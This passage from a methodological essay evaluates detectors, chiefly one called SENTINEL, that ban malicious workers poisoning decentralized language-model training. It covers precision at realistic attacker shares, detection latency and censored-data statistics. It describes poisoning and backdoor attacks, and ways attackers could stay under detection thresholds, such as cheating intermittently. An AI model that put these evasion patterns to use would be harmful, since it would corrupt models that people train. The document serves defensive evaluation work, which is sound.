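Their shares of 25% and 37.5% follow this practice, and they defend these values as a worst case. They want to deter attackers by showing that the system survives extreme conditions, without implying that so many attackers will turn up. That is a good reason to test at high shares, but with fixed error rates, a high share is the best case for precision. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for detecting rare events, but warns that both can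 mislead if the experiment inflates the share of attacks.

Estimates for deployed systems are far lower. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) covers federated learning on phones, where earlier papers had assumed that 20% to 50% of participants were compromised. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. The paper puts the practical limit at 0.1% for attackers that can only tamper with a phone's training data, and at 0.01% for attackers that control the updates it sends. Even 0.01% of Gboard's installations is 100,000 phones, which would cost about $2.5 million at the paper's price of about $25 per device. An attacker with 10% or more of the phones would more plausibly be an insider, who could probably control the server as well.

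These estimates assume that the operator keeps out fake accounts. Otherwise, an attacker can reach the same share for far less money. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) puts the cost of a 5% share at $17,000 if the attacker takes over 170 of 3,400 real participants, but at $179 if the attacker adds 179 fake participants to 3,400 honest ones. A 30% share requires 1,458 fakes and costs $1,458.

A public pipeline run is more like the case with fake participants, because anyone can join. An attacker would need 729 machines to hold 30% of a run with 1,700 honest workers. These would cost about $880 an hour at the rental price of $1.21 per worker that Dolatabadi and colleagues quote. Attacker shares of 10% or more are therefore conceivable in open runs. The phone estimates also don't apply to small runs, since a single attacker among 104 workers is already about 1%.

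Nobody knows the share of attackers in advance, so it makes sense to test several. *XFED* (2026), a paper on attacks against federated learning, varies the share from 1% to 30%. For a detector like SENTINEL, the lowest setting should be a single attacker.

How the attackers are spread over the stages matters too. In the standard 5,000-step runs, Dolatabadi and colleagues place 2 or 3 of them among the 8 workers at each stage, so honest workers start with a majority in every stage. Random assignment would often remove that majority. If each worker has a 37.5% chance of being malicious, attackers have a 35% chance of making up at least half of a given stage, and a 99.6% chance of doing so in at least one of 13 stages. The chance of at least one such stage is still 79% when the share of attackers is 25%, and 6% when it is 10%.

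The paper does prove that random assignment preserves the honest majority with probability 1 − ε, as long as the number of attackers is at most

ds/2 − s·√((d/2)·ln(s/ε)),

where *d* is the number of workers per stage and *s* the number of stages. With *d* = 8, *s* = 13 and ε = 5%, however, this limit is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a run of this size. The published results at 37.5% describe attackers that happen to be evenly spread.

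### How much one run can show

Many of SENTINEL's basic runs have a recall of 100%, apparently 24 of 24 attackers, but the detector could still miss attackers in future runs. If its true recall were *r* and each catch were independent, it would catch all 24 with probability *r*²⁴. This probability falls to 2.5% at *r* = 86%, so the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 86% to 100%.

The estimates from the mixed-attack run on C4 are less certain. Its 36 catches out of 39 are compatible with a recall between 79% and 98%, and its 7 false bans out of 65 with a false-positive rate between 4% and 21%. The uncertainty in the false-positive rate greatly affects any extrapolation to low shares of attackers. With recall held at 92.3% and a 1% share of attackers, precision could be anywhere from 4% to 17%, even if recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on the share.

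All these intervals are too narrow because the workers at one stage are not independent. SENTINEL compares them with the same moving average and derives their thresholds from a common history, so a corrupted average can affect all eight. If the two attackers at each stage were always caught or missed together, 24 catches would provide only as much information as 12, and the lower limit for recall would fall from 86% to about 74%. Errors can also spread from one stage to the next, so the safest unit to count is the whole run.

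Evaluators should therefore repeat runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine an experiment's random choices. Dolatabadi and colleagues did this for only two attacks, delayed activations and "invisible" noise in activations, because of the cost. They used five seeds for each attack, varying both the model's starting parameters and the choice of malicious workers. Recall was 100% in every run. F1 was 100% in all five runs with noise and averaged 99.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.8, for delayed activations.

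The average of 99.6% fits four perfect runs and one run with a single false ban. But in the main results, the single run of the same attack on C4 has a precision of 88.9%, which implies three false bans. The corresponding runs on FineWeb and OpenWebText imply four and three. Chance seems unlikely to explain the difference between one false ban in five runs and ten in three, so the settings may have changed between the two sets of experiments.

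The choice of attacks also limits what can be learned from the repetitions, because SENTINEL had already caught every attacker in both cases and recall could not improve. Repeats would have been more informative for "invisible" noise in gradients, where in one setting SENTINEL caught 19 of 24 attackers on C4, 18 on FineWeb and 22 on OpenWebText. One run per dataset is not enough to tell whether these differences come from the datasets or from chance.

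An evaluator comparing two detectors should give both the same seeds, attackers and starting times, so that differences between easy and difficult runs largely cancel out.

### Averaging over attacks

A single average over many attacks depends on how the evaluator groups them. SENTINEL's mean F1 over its 24 basic attacks on C4 is 80.5%. Its F1 is zero on four of them, all variants of gradient sign flipping. If each of the five attack families counts once for activations and once for gradients, the mean rises to 87.7%. Adding up the counts across all 24 attacks gives 462 of 576 attackers caught and 13 false bans, for an F1 of 87.9%, assuming no false bans in the four runs with an F1 of zero.

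Any of these averages is acceptable, but an evaluator should choose one before seeing the results. Averaging by family is usually better, because adding another variant of an easy attack then has little effect on the score. The evaluator should also report the score for the family the detector handles worst alongside the average, because attackers choose their own methods and have no reason to use every family equally often.

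In mixed-attack runs, each attacker receives a random attack, so recall depends partly on how many receive one that is hard to detect. In the test on rented machines, recall was 75% against mixed gradient attacks and 66.7% when activation attacks were included. Dolatabadi and colleagues attribute the low recall to attackers with weak attacks. Fixing the number of attackers for each attack type and reporting recall by type would make such runs easier to compare.

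### Runs without attackers

Runs without attackers are worth including, even though recall is undefined in them, because they show how many honest workers the detector bans when no attack disturbs training. All their workers are honest, so each one counts towards that estimate. If SENTINEL banned none of the 128 workers in one such run, its false-positive rate under those conditions could still be as high as 2.8%. Three runs with no bans would lower that limit to about 1%. When 1% of workers are malicious, a precision of 90% requires a false-positive rate of roughly 0.1% or less. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 29 attack-free runs with no false bans, and more if false bans tend to occur together.

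## Why the time to a ban matters when F1 is the same

Dolatabadi and colleagues report identical scores for two of SENTINEL's tests on C4. Attackers sent activations from 100 steps earlier in one test and flipped the signs of a random 30% of their activations in the other. Both tests had a precision of 88.9%, a recall of 100%, an F1 of 94.1% and a final validation loss of 3.841. The precision and recall imply that SENTINEL banned 24 attackers and 3 honest workers in each test. However, SENTINEL took an average of 13.21 iterations to ban an attacker that sent old activations and 70.91 to ban one that flipped signs.

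F1 cannot show how long a ban took because it only counts bans. A ban 10 iterations after the attack starts and a ban 3,000 iterations after it starts each add one true positive, although 3,000 iterations is more than half of a 5,000-iteration run.

### From a false activation to damaged parameters

A false activation that escapes a flag corrupts the later stages and the backward pass on its path through the model. The damage then outlasts the iteration in three ways:

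1. The eight workers at each stage average their parameter gradients and all apply the result, so one-eighth of every copy's step comes from the corrupted path.
2. AdamW, the optimiser in these runs, keeps running averages of past gradients, so a bad gradient also influences later steps.
3. The verifier adds the false activation to the moving average by which it judges workers.

A ban prevents further false activations but reverses none of these effects.

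A flag limits the damage before the ban, because the verifiers then replace the affected gradients with the moving average. Some damage may remain, because SENTINEL still passes the flagged activation forward so that the attacker sees no change in behaviour. Later workers take that activation as input, and their parameter gradients depend on their input as well as on the gradient they receive. In the test on rented machines, Dolatabadi and colleagues sent zeros instead of the moving average and found that this made training more stable.

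### When honest workers start to look suspicious

Suppose a stage has eight workers. Six are honest and send values near 0, and two are attackers that send 4 without being flagged. The moving average drifts towards 1, so an honest worker's distance from it grows from 0 to 1, while an attacker's distance shrinks from 4 to 3.

The speed of this drift follows from a proof by Dolatabadi and colleagues. If a share γ of the workers at a stage shift their activations by ε in the same direction, then after *t* iterations the moving average is off by

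γ · ε · (1 − βᵗ).

With SENTINEL's β of 0.9 for activations, the error reaches half of its maximum in about 7 iterations and 90% in about 22. In the example, the average would be at 0.47 after 6 iterations, 0.75 after 13 and almost 1 after 71. So the first 20 or so iterations matter most for the moving average. After a ban, the error fades at the same rate, but the thresholds take longer to recover because the verifier calculates them from the unflagged distances of the last 100 iterations.

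Late detection can therefore also lower precision. On C4, SENTINEL stopped nine of the twelve activation attacks in under seven iterations on average and banned no honest workers in those runs. The other three attacks took more than 13 iterations to stop, and all three runs had false bans. This is consistent with late detection causing false bans, but an attack that resembles normal variation could also cause both slow bans and false bans without one leading to the other.

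Other results don't fit the pattern. On FineWeb, SENTINEL took only 3.58 iterations to ban attackers that flipped the signs of 10% of their activations, yet it also banned 23 honest workers. On C4, it took between 102 and 230 iterations to ban attackers that added "invisible" noise to gradients, and it banned no honest workers. The size of the disturbance in each iteration probably matters as much as its duration. In a separate test, false positives rose significantly when more than 60% of the attackers acted at the same time.

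Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested attackers that knew how SENTINEL works. These attackers kept their own moving average and sent values close to an older version of it, pushed towards a fixed target. SENTINEL banned all of them and no honest workers. The researchers' explanation is that an attacker's average covers only part of the signals that make up the verifier's average. The result is encouraging, but this attack was conspicuous enough to be flagged, and the moving average is most at risk from attackers that stay below the threshold.

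### Random routing spreads the error

The danger is greater in SWARM, which Dolatabadi and colleagues used on the rented machines. Results follow a fixed path in the standard experiment, but in SWARM each trainer sends its data at every stage to whichever worker is free. The test's 32 trainers also served as verifiers, and each kept its own moving averages.

In the fixed layout, the verifier averages the activations of all eight workers before each update, so one unflagged attacker has a weight of 1.25% (one-eighth of 10%). A SWARM trainer updates its average with one worker's output at a time, so an unflagged attacker's output has the full 10% weight in that update.

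The attacker also reaches many trainers quickly. Each step had 128 portions of data, or four per trainer. If a trainer picked one of a stage's eight workers at random for each portion, it would have a 59% chance (7/8 to the fourth power) of avoiding a particular attacker for a whole step. After five steps, about 30 of the 32 trainers would have used the attacker at least once.

One undetected worker can therefore lead to the false accusation of a whole stage. In the fixed layout, according to Dolatabadi and colleagues, the worst case is that the verifiers wrongly flag all the workers on one path. SWARM's trainers also share a count of violations, and each worker handles about 16 portions per step, so an honest worker could in principle collect enough flags for a ban in a single step.

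### Counting exposure

A simple measure of exposure is the number of corrupted submissions that the system accepts before it bans the attackers:

accepted submissions = attackers × latency × share not blocked.

If the system blocks nothing before a ban and each attacker sends one corrupted result per iteration, 24 attackers get 144 corrupted results through at a latency of 6 iterations and 2,400 at a latency of 100.

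SENTINEL does block some submissions before a ban, because it treats flagged submissions differently from unflagged ones. A ban usually takes five flags, so an attacker with a latency of 6 has had about one unflagged submission by the time it is banned, and one with a latency of 100 has had about 95. These counts are approximate because extreme deviations lead to an immediate ban and long clean periods cancel flags.

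| Average latency | Submissions from 24 attackers | Unflagged, if five flags lead to the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 144 | 24 |
| 13.21 (old activations) | 317 | 197 |
| 70.91 (flipped signs) | 1,702 | 1,582 |
| 100 | 2,400 | 2,280 |

Increasing the time to a ban from 6 to 100 iterations multiplies it by 17, but multiplies the number of unflagged submissions by 95. If flags block most of the harm, differences in latency understate differences in exposure to harm.

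An average over banned attackers leaves out the ones that were missed, so those need to be included as well. In one test with "invisible" noise in gradients on C4, SENTINEL banned 19 attackers after an average of 230 iterations, during which they made about 4,400 submissions in total. It never caught the other five. If each of those five was active for just 1,000 steps, they would have added 5,000 more submissions.

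### Some attacks do more harm per iteration

Exposure counts every corrupted submission equally, but their effects differ. For small changes to activations, Dolatabadi and colleagues derive an upper limit on the resulting error in a stage's averaged parameter gradient:

error ≤ γ · G · ε.

As before, γ is the share of attackers at the stage and ε is the size of the change. G measures how much the stage and those after it can amplify a change. If each later stage could enlarge a change by 10%, ten stages could enlarge it by a factor of 2.6. An attacker near the start of the model may therefore do more harm in one iteration than an attacker near the end. The limit describes the worst case and does not predict the actual damage.

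Runs without a detector show how much the attacks differ in strength. Without SENTINEL, the clean run ended with a loss of 3.821. The loss ended at 7.675 when attackers sent old activations, 4.567 when they flipped 30% of the signs, and only 3.892 when they added a random offset to their activations. Banning the random-offset attackers late can't raise the loss much, since never banning them raised it by only 0.07.

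The two tests with equal F1 both ended with a loss 0.022 above that of SENTINEL's clean run, although one had more than five times the latency of the other. The extra 58 iterations may still have done harm. Without a detector, old activations raised the final loss by about five times as much as flipped signs did, so a short exposure to old activations may have done as much damage as a long exposure to flipped signs.

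A fairer comparison uses two similar attacks. Without a detector, flipping 10% of the signs was about as harmful as flipping 30%, with final losses of 4.619 and 4.567. With SENTINEL, the results were as follows:

| Dataset | Signs flipped | Average latency | False bans | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 10% | 6.52 | 0 | 3.822 |
| C4 | 30% | 70.91 | 3 | 3.841 |
| OpenWebText | 10% | 6.29 | 0 | 3.779 |
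| OpenWebText | 30% | 25.62 | 1 | 3.779 |

On C4, the final loss was 0.019 higher with the slower bans. Chance is not an obvious explanation, since the final loss had a standard deviation of only 0.004 to 0.008 in the repeated runs with other attacks, but there is only one run of each kind. The three false bans may also have contributed. On OpenWebText, there was no difference. These results neither establish nor rule out that slower bans raised the final loss.

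The final loss is also a poor measure of temporary damage, because the model can recover before training ends. In one sign-flipping run, two attackers at the same stage started at iterations 1,600 and 4,411, which left the model 3,400 steps to recover from the earlier attack and almost 600 to recover from the later one.

### The loss during an attack

Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random spot checks for pipelines because an attacker could do its harm before anyone checked it. In their runs without a detector, certain attacks seriously damaged training within a few iterations.

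Gorbunov and colleagues use spot checks under data parallelism, where clipping limits the damage of each step. Their experiments show what happens to a model before and after the bans. In the main experiment, 16 workers, 7 of them malicious, trained an image classifier. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked in every step until the protocol banned them.

In one attack, 7 of the 16 workers were malicious and reversed their gradients and multiplied them by 1,000. If all the honest gradients were equal to *g*, a plain average would be (9*g* − 7,000*g*)/16, or about −437*g*. Without a defence, a single step would move the model hundreds of times the normal distance in the wrong direction.

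The protocol usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. One validator per step and strong clipping were enough for the model to recover from every attack except one, in which the attackers coordinated small deviations that stayed within the normal spread. To recover from that attack, it needed two validators, which used an eighth of the computing power.

The expected wait for a spot check follows from a formula in the paper. With *n* workers, *k* validators per step and a malicious share δ, a worker waits on average

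n / (k · (1 − δ))

steps for a check by an honest validator. With 16 workers, one validator and 7 attackers, that is about 28 steps. Doubling the number of validators halves the wait. It also halves the term for attacks in the paper's limit on how many iterations training needs, so in this theory faster detection directly reduces the cost of an attack.

Gorbunov and colleagues also tested attackers that cheat only in every tenth step. The attacks lasted ten times as long, but their peak effect was smaller. This is consistent with the formula for exposure. An attacker that cheats in every step sends about 28 false gradients before an honest validator catches it. An attacker that cheats in every tenth step also sends about 28, but over about 280 steps. Latency is ten times higher while exposure stays the same, so a comparison of latencies should state how often the attackers cheated.

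In a larger experiment, 64 machines, 31 of them malicious, trained the language model ALBERT-large. When the attackers began reversing their gradients at step 5,000, the damage to the loss peaked about 20 steps later. The protocol took 100 to 150 steps to ban all 31 attackers, and the loss returned to that of an attack-free run after about 150 steps. Attackers that sent large gradients in the same random direction from step 1,000 had a weaker but longer effect. Each attack had only one run.

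The early peak suggests that delay in banning attackers does more harm early in the attack than later. By the time the protocol banned the last attackers, the loss was probably already falling, because earlier bans had weakened the attack. Banning the last attacker after 100 steps instead of 150 might hardly change the peak, while banning most attackers within 10 steps could lower it considerably. A measurement at the end of training would not show these differences.

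Recovery time is a useful addition to detection latency. Gorbunov and colleagues measure it as the number of iterations until the loss improves on its value before the attack. In their two main setups, where almost half of the workers were malicious, the longest recovery took less than a thirtieth of the total training time. They use this figure to decide how long newcomers must compute honestly before their gradients count, so that the model can recover and make some progress before a banned attacker returns under a new identity.

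These recovery times may not apply to SENTINEL. It does not clip activations, so an attack that goes unflagged for a while could do more damage.

### What repair costs

If the model doesn't recover on its own, the organiser can return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and repeat the training from there. The checkpoint has to date from before the onset of the attack. If the software saves one every *K* steps and an attack can begin at any point between two of them, the organiser loses on average

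latency + K/2

steps. With a checkpoint every 500 steps, a latency of 6 means repeating about 256 steps, and a latency of 100 means repeating about 350. When latency is short, the interval between checkpoints accounts for most of the cost. Long latencies bring a further problem, because the software may already have deleted the last clean checkpoint.

In a public run, the organiser also has to estimate when the attack began, because a subtle attack may start long before the first flag or the ban. The organiser should also restore the detector's moving averages and thresholds from the same checkpoint as the model, or the detector will evaluate the repeated steps using values corrupted by the attack.

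Some federated learning methods are designed to avoid repeating all this work. *FedRecover* (2022) describes a way to reconstruct the model from historical information after the server has detected and removed malicious participants. The goal is to match a model trained from scratch without them, and the paper proves that the two models are the same in some scenarios.

*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) describes a related scheme. The server stores the participants' updates and copies of the model, and uses them to estimate what the remaining participants would have sent if the attackers had never taken part. After an initial phase, the participants only compute the exact updates that the server requests at regular intervals to correct the errors that build up in its estimates. A longer detection latency makes this buildup worse because the server has to reconstruct more rounds.

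The scheme also fails if the server detects an attacker in the first window of training, when there are no earlier values to build on. This weakness is minor because restarting so early loses little training.

Pipelines would make this kind of reconstruction much harder. In federated learning, each participant sends a separate update, which the server can leave out when it recalculates the model. In a pipeline, a false activation also changes the gradients of honest workers, so leaving out the attacker's own submissions isn't enough. Storage would also be a problem, because keeping the parameter gradients of all eight copies of the 0.6-billion-parameter model for 5,000 steps would take about 46 terabytes at two bytes per number. For a pipeline, going back to a checkpoint is probably more practical, and each additional iteration before the ban adds one step to repeat.

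## Measure the iterations from first attack to ban

Detection latency runs from an attacker's onset to its ban, but it also needs a rule for counting the first iteration. Several attacks in the tests by Dolatabadi and colleagues score exactly 1.0, presumably because a ban in the same iteration as the first corrupted result counts as 1. For a single attacker, then,

latency = iteration of the ban − iteration of onset + 1.

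Leaving out the "+ 1" lowers every latency by one. This matters when typical latencies are around six, so a paper should state which formula it uses.

### Three intervals

Suppose an attacker sends its first corrupted result in iteration 2,000, and the system first flags it in iteration 2,003 and bans it in iteration 2,009. The latency is 10 iterations, counting both the first and the last. The system let through three corrupted results before the first flag, and the attacker then stayed in the run as a suspect for seven iterations. If the software still uses one of the attacker's results in iteration 2,010, removal takes one iteration longer than the ban.

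In SENTINEL, verifiers start replacing the affected gradients as soon as a worker gets its first flag. The time from onset to first flag therefore measures how long harmful gradients get through, while the time from first flag to ban mainly measures how long a suspected worker stays in the run.

This division works well only if every submission after the first flag is also flagged. Suppose two attackers each have a latency of 10 and collect five flags, one in its last five iterations and the other in iterations 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10. Each got five corrupted results past the verifiers, but the second attacker looks harmless if we measure only the time to the first flag. An evaluation should therefore also count the unflagged submissions between the first flag and the ban.

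Dolatabadi and colleagues publish only the total. Their plots of individual workers include three attackers that were flagged immediately, but these may not be typical of the slower cases.

The last interval, from ban to removal, is probably negligible in their simulated runs. It could be longer in SWARM, where the trainers share a table of violations and bans, because a trainer that hasn't yet read the latest entry may keep sending work to a banned worker. The published pseudocode also has each trainer read a worker's count, add one and write it back. If two trainers do this at the same moment, both may read 3 and write 4, which leaves one violation uncounted and delays the ban. The pseudocode bans a worker only when the count exceeds the maximum, so with a maximum of five the ban would follow the sixth violation. A real implementation may handle this differently, but a test on real machines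 should record when the last result from a banned worker entered the training.

Some detectors raise an alarm before they identify the worker that caused it. Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training*, train several small models at once, each on a different random subset of devices. If one model drifts away from the others, every device that helped to train it becomes a suspect, and a second step traces the cause to particular devices. They measure "time-to-detection" in rounds. Because an alarm alone does not remove any device, an evaluator of such a method has to specify whether the measured time ends at the alarm or when the detector identifies the device.

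### The onset of an attacker that comes and goes

An attacker may alternate between corrupted and correct results. The clock should start at its first corrupted result and keep running through the pauses.

In SENTINEL, 100 clean steps cancel one violation. An attacker that sends one corrupted result, behaves for 100 steps and then repeats the pattern would therefore never have more than one violation on its record, even if every corrupted result were flagged. Over 4,000 steps, it could send about 40 corrupted results. Counting from the first one would show that SENTINEL never banned the attacker. Restarting the count after every pause would hide this failure, because the evaluator would record 40 immediate flags instead.

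A detector can also ban an attacker by accident before its attack starts. This happened in the OpenWebText run with 1% of gradient signs flipped, and it may also have happened on C4 when attackers sent random numbers as activations. Recall in that run was 100% and the average latency was 6.48 iterations. The average of 24 whole numbers can't round to 6.48, but the average of 23 can, so one of the 24 attackers may have had no valid latency. An evaluation should list such bans separately.

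Latency has no natural end point for detectors that judge each round separately and never ban anyone. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) uses two other measures for FedMAST, a method that filters out updates meant to plant hidden behaviour in a model. Among rounds in which an attacker is active, it counts "perfect rounds", where FedMAST rejects every malicious update and no honest one, and "zero-catch rounds", where it rejects no malicious update. Against one attack, FedMAST rejected 92.27% of malicious updates, but only 9.39% of attacker-active rounds were perfect. For an intermittent attacker, the share of zero-catch rounds is more informative than an average over all rounds, because it excludes rounds without an attack.

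### Iterations, seconds or submissions

Iterations are a sensible unit when every worker submits one result per model update, because they relate directly to the number of damaged updates and the amount of training the organiser may have to repeat.

Latency in seconds matters to anyone who has to respond to an attack or pay for the machines. At SENTINEL's published speed of 12,966 tokens per second on OpenWebText, an iteration of 98,304 tokens takes about 7.6 seconds, so the average latency of 52.7 iterations against mixed attacks is almost seven minutes. If a defence halved that speed by duplicating work, the same number of iterations would take more than 13 minutes. Latency in seconds therefore reflects how much a defence slows training, but it also depends on the hardware, which makes it a poor basis for comparing papers.

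Submissions are a better unit than iterations when attackers cheat at different rates, as in the spot-check experiments of Gorbunov and colleagues, or when some workers take part more often than others. Under SWARM, a worker makes so many submissions per step that it could collect all five violations within one iteration.

In federated learning, the server often selects only some of the participants in each round. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that a malicious participant can attack only in rounds when it is selected. Its onset is therefore the first selected round in which it sends a corrupted update. Rounds when it is not selected give the detector no new evidence about it.

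Behfar and Mortier calculate how much this slows down detectors that need several observations of each participant. If a participant takes part in each round with probability *q*, the number of observations after *T* rounds follows a binomial distribution with mean *qT*. With *q* = 10%, even a detector that identifies every attacker at its fifth submission takes 50 rounds on average, and after 20 rounds about 96% of participants have fewer than five observations. Reporting latency in both rounds and submissions separates the detector's own delay from the wait for data.

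### The minimum set by design

A worker flagged once per iteration from the start of its attack reaches SENTINEL's limit of five violations in the fifth iteration. Most of the obvious attacks on activations take longer, averaging about 6.3 to 6.5 iterations.

Dolatabadi and colleagues don't explain the extra time, but their procedure suggests a reason. Attackers start in groups of six, and a verifier doesn't test a worker's activations in an iteration if another worker earlier on the same path has already been flagged. If two attackers share a path, SENTINEL bans the first after about 5 iterations and the second after about 10. With six attackers placed at random on eight paths, each has an average of 0.3 others ahead of it on its path, which adds 1.5 iterations and raises the expected latency to 6.5.

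The same calculation for the test with 256 workers, where about 20 attackers start together on 16 paths, gives 7.6 to 7.8 iterations, close to the published average of 7.96 for its two most obvious activation attacks. In the 30,000-step runs, where only one attacker starts at a time, the median is 5. If this explanation is right, latency was longer in the larger test because more attackers shared a path, not because the detector took longer to recognise them. The delay would do little harm, because the verifiers already replace the gradients on that path.

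Extreme deviations bypass the counter. When attackers in the C4 experiments replaced gradients with ones or random numbers, or added a random offset to them, SENTINEL banned the attackers in the first iteration, for a latency of 1.0.

Averages between 1 and 5, such as the 3.58 iterations for 10% sign flipping on FineWeb, are harder to interpret. Some of those attackers may have deviated enough for an immediate ban. Others may have already had false flags when they began attacking, so fewer than five new ones were enough to ban them. The 23 false bans in that run make the second explanation plausible. If so, the latency was short partly because the detector was flagging too many workers.

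Other designs have minimums of their own:

- Behfar and Mortier's procedure looks for anomalies only every *c* rounds. If attacks start at random and the next check always succeeds, the average latency is (*c* + 1)/2, or 5.5 rounds for a check every ten.
- Al Mallah, López and colleagues (2021), in *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation*, judge each worker by its own history. One of their tests measures the angle between successive updates, so it can't reach a verdict on a worker's first submission.

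A paper should report this minimum next to the measured latency. Lowering SENTINEL's limit from five violations to three would shorten the latency for an obvious attack by two iterations without making the detector better at recognising the attack.

### Mean and median

SENTINEL's longest runs show how much the choice of average matters. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained two models for 30,000 steps on each of three datasets. Attackers started one at a time, each using a randomly chosen attack.

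| Model | Dataset | Recall | Median latency | Mean latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT, 0.25 billion parameters | C4 | 86.1% | 5.0 | 44.07 |
| NanoGPT, 0.25 billion parameters | FineWeb | 86.1% | 5.0 | 62.13 |
| NanoGPT, 0.25 billion parameters | OpenWebText | 91.7% | 5.0 | 320.43 |
| Llama-3, 0.6 billion parameters | C4 | 86.4% | 5.0 | 263.51 |
| Llama-3, 0.6 billion parameters | FineWeb | 88.6% | 5.0 | 108.73 |
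| Llama-3, 0.6 billion parameters | OpenWebText | 88.6% | 5.0 | 44.06 |

The median detection latencies are all the same, but with NanoGPT the mean is seven times as high on OpenWebText as on C4. A few attackers that lasted a very long time must account for most of that difference.

The mean and median together still don't show how many attackers the detector was slow to ban. The recall of 91.7% for NanoGPT on OpenWebText fits 33 of 36 attackers caught. If 32 of those 33 lasted 5 iterations and one lasted about 10,400, the mean would be about 320 and the median 5. The mean and median would also be about 320 and 5 if 17 attackers lasted 5 iterations and the other 16, nearly half of those caught, lasted about 656 each.

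The mean is a bad guide to the typical case, but multiplying it by the number of banned attackers gives the total time they were active. The median equals SENTINEL's limit of five violations in all six runs, so it contains little information beyond that setting. Adding the 75th and 90th percentiles would show whether the long latencies belong to one attacker or to many.

### Attackers that the detector never bans

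Both averages leave out the attackers that SENTINEL never banned, so a detector can look faster because it missed the difficult ones.

In one test on C4, attackers added "invisible" noise to their gradients at the 90% setting. Recall was 75%, so the mean latency of 101.89 describes 18 attackers and leaves out the other 6. Suppose that the evaluator had watched every attacker for 2,000 iterations and counted each missed one as 2,000. The mean would then be

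0.75 × 101.89 + 0.25 × 2,000 ≈ 576.

The 2,000 is an assumption for illustration, and a longer period would give a higher mean. The table also applies this assumption to other published results.

| Attack | Recall | Published mean | Missed attackers counted as 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient noise, 90% setting | 75.0% | 101.89 | 576 |
| Gradient noise, 95% setting | 79.2% | 229.68 | up to 599 |
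| Gradient noise, 99% setting | 79.2% | 211.00 | up to 584 |
| Gradient sign flipping | 0% | N/A | 2,000 |
| Random gradients, 256 workers | 100% | 124.08 | up to 124 |
| Activation offset, 256 workers | 25.6% | 65.15 | 1,504 |

The values marked "up to" would be lower if any banned attacker had lasted more than 2,000 iterations. The published means differ by a factor of more than two across the three noise settings, but the difference nearly disappears when the missed attackers are included.

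In the test with 256 workers, SENTINEL banned every attacker that sent random gradients but missed almost three-quarters of those that added an offset to activations. Yet the published mean number of iterations from first attack to ban is about half as large for the activation offset as for random gradients.

The sign-flipping row has no published mean because SENTINEL banned none of those attackers. "N/A" is correct there, but any average of the column has to skip it and so leaves out the worst results. The table also shows "N/A" for the clean run, which had no attackers to ban.

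The medians also leave out the missed attackers. For NanoGPT on C4, a median of 5 among 31 banned attackers means only that at least 16 of them, or 44% of all 36 attackers, were banned within five iterations. The medians don't measure impact either, so they alone don't establish the conclusion Dolatabadi and colleagues draw from them, that SENTINEL can detect the majority of attacks with significant impact within that time.

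### Three measures that include everyone

A missed attacker's detection latency is unknown, but it must be longer than the time the evaluator watched the attacker. Statisticians call an observation "censored" when it ends like this, before the event of interest. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive at the end of a study, and they keep those patients in the data without assuming when they will die.

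Consider six invented attackers:

| Attacker | Iterations observed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | ban |
| B | 5 | ban |
| C | 12 | ban |
| D | 80 | ban |
| E | 400 | still active at the end of the run |
| F | 40 | still active at the end of the run |

The usual report would give a recall of 4/6, or 67%, and a mean latency of 25.5 iterations, from A to D alone.

Recall within *k* iterations is the share of all attackers that the detector bans within *k* iterations of their first attack. For the six attackers, it is 2/6 (33%) at *k* = 5 and 3/6 (50%) at *k* = 20. It is easy to calculate and explain, and an organiser can choose *k* according to how much exposure the model can tolerate. At *k* = 100, however, the evaluator can't tell whether recall is 4/6 or 5/6, because they watched F for only 40 iterations and don't know whether the detector would have banned it by the 100th. The evaluator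 should report both values.

The Kaplan–Meier curve estimates the share of attackers still active at each point and makes use of F for as long as it was under observation. At every iteration with a ban, the evaluator divides the number of bans by the number of attackers still under observation, and multiplies the previous share by one minus the result:

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all ban times up to t,

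where *dᵢ* is the number of bans at that time and *nᵢ* the number of attackers under observation just before it.

| Iteration | Under observation | Bans | Estimated share still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 4/6 = 66.7% |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 66.7% × 3/4 = 50% |
| 80 | 2 | 1 | 50% × 1/2 = 25% |

F leaves the calculation after iteration 40, so only D and E remain at iteration 80. The estimated recall within 100 iterations is 75%, between the two limits of 67% and 83%. The curve reaches 50% at iteration 12, so the median time to ban is 12 iterations for all six attackers, compared with 8.5 for the four that were banned.

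The estimate assumes that attackers whose observation ends early are as easy to catch as the rest. That may be false in SENTINEL's runs, because earlier attacks can distort the averages and thresholds that verifiers apply to later attacks. It would also be false in a public run if attackers tended to quit just before a ban. With only six attackers, each ban shifts the curve substantially, so the evaluator should print the number of attackers still under observation below the curve.

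To give a single figure, the evaluator can calculate the mean up to a fixed horizon *H*, counting every attacker that lasts longer as *H*. This method produced the noise attack's 576. With a horizon of 40, the six values are 5, 5, 12, 40, 40 and 40, and their mean is 23.7. The evaluator doesn't need to estimate any of these values, having watched every unbanned attacker for at least 40 iterations.

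With a horizon of 100, F's value is unknown, but the area under the Kaplan–Meier curve still gives an estimate:

5 × 1 + 7 × 0.667 + 68 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.25 ≈ 48.7 iterations.

This is almost twice the usual mean of 25.5. Extending the horizon to 400 iterations raises the figure to 123.7, because the curve stays at 25% for another 300. The figure is therefore meaningless without its horizon, and two detectors can be compared only over the same horizon.

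All three measures ignore honest workers, so a detector that banned everyone in the first iteration would score perfectly on each. Evaluators therefore need to report the false-positive rate as well, unless they use one of the scores that combine F1 with latency.

### Attacks that start late

In a run of fixed length, a detector has less time to catch an attacker that starts late. For example, SENTINEL had fewer than 600 iterations to ban the sign-flipping attacker that started at iteration 4,411 of 5,000. With a horizon of 2,000 iterations, every attack in a 5,000-iteration run would have to start by about iteration 3,000.

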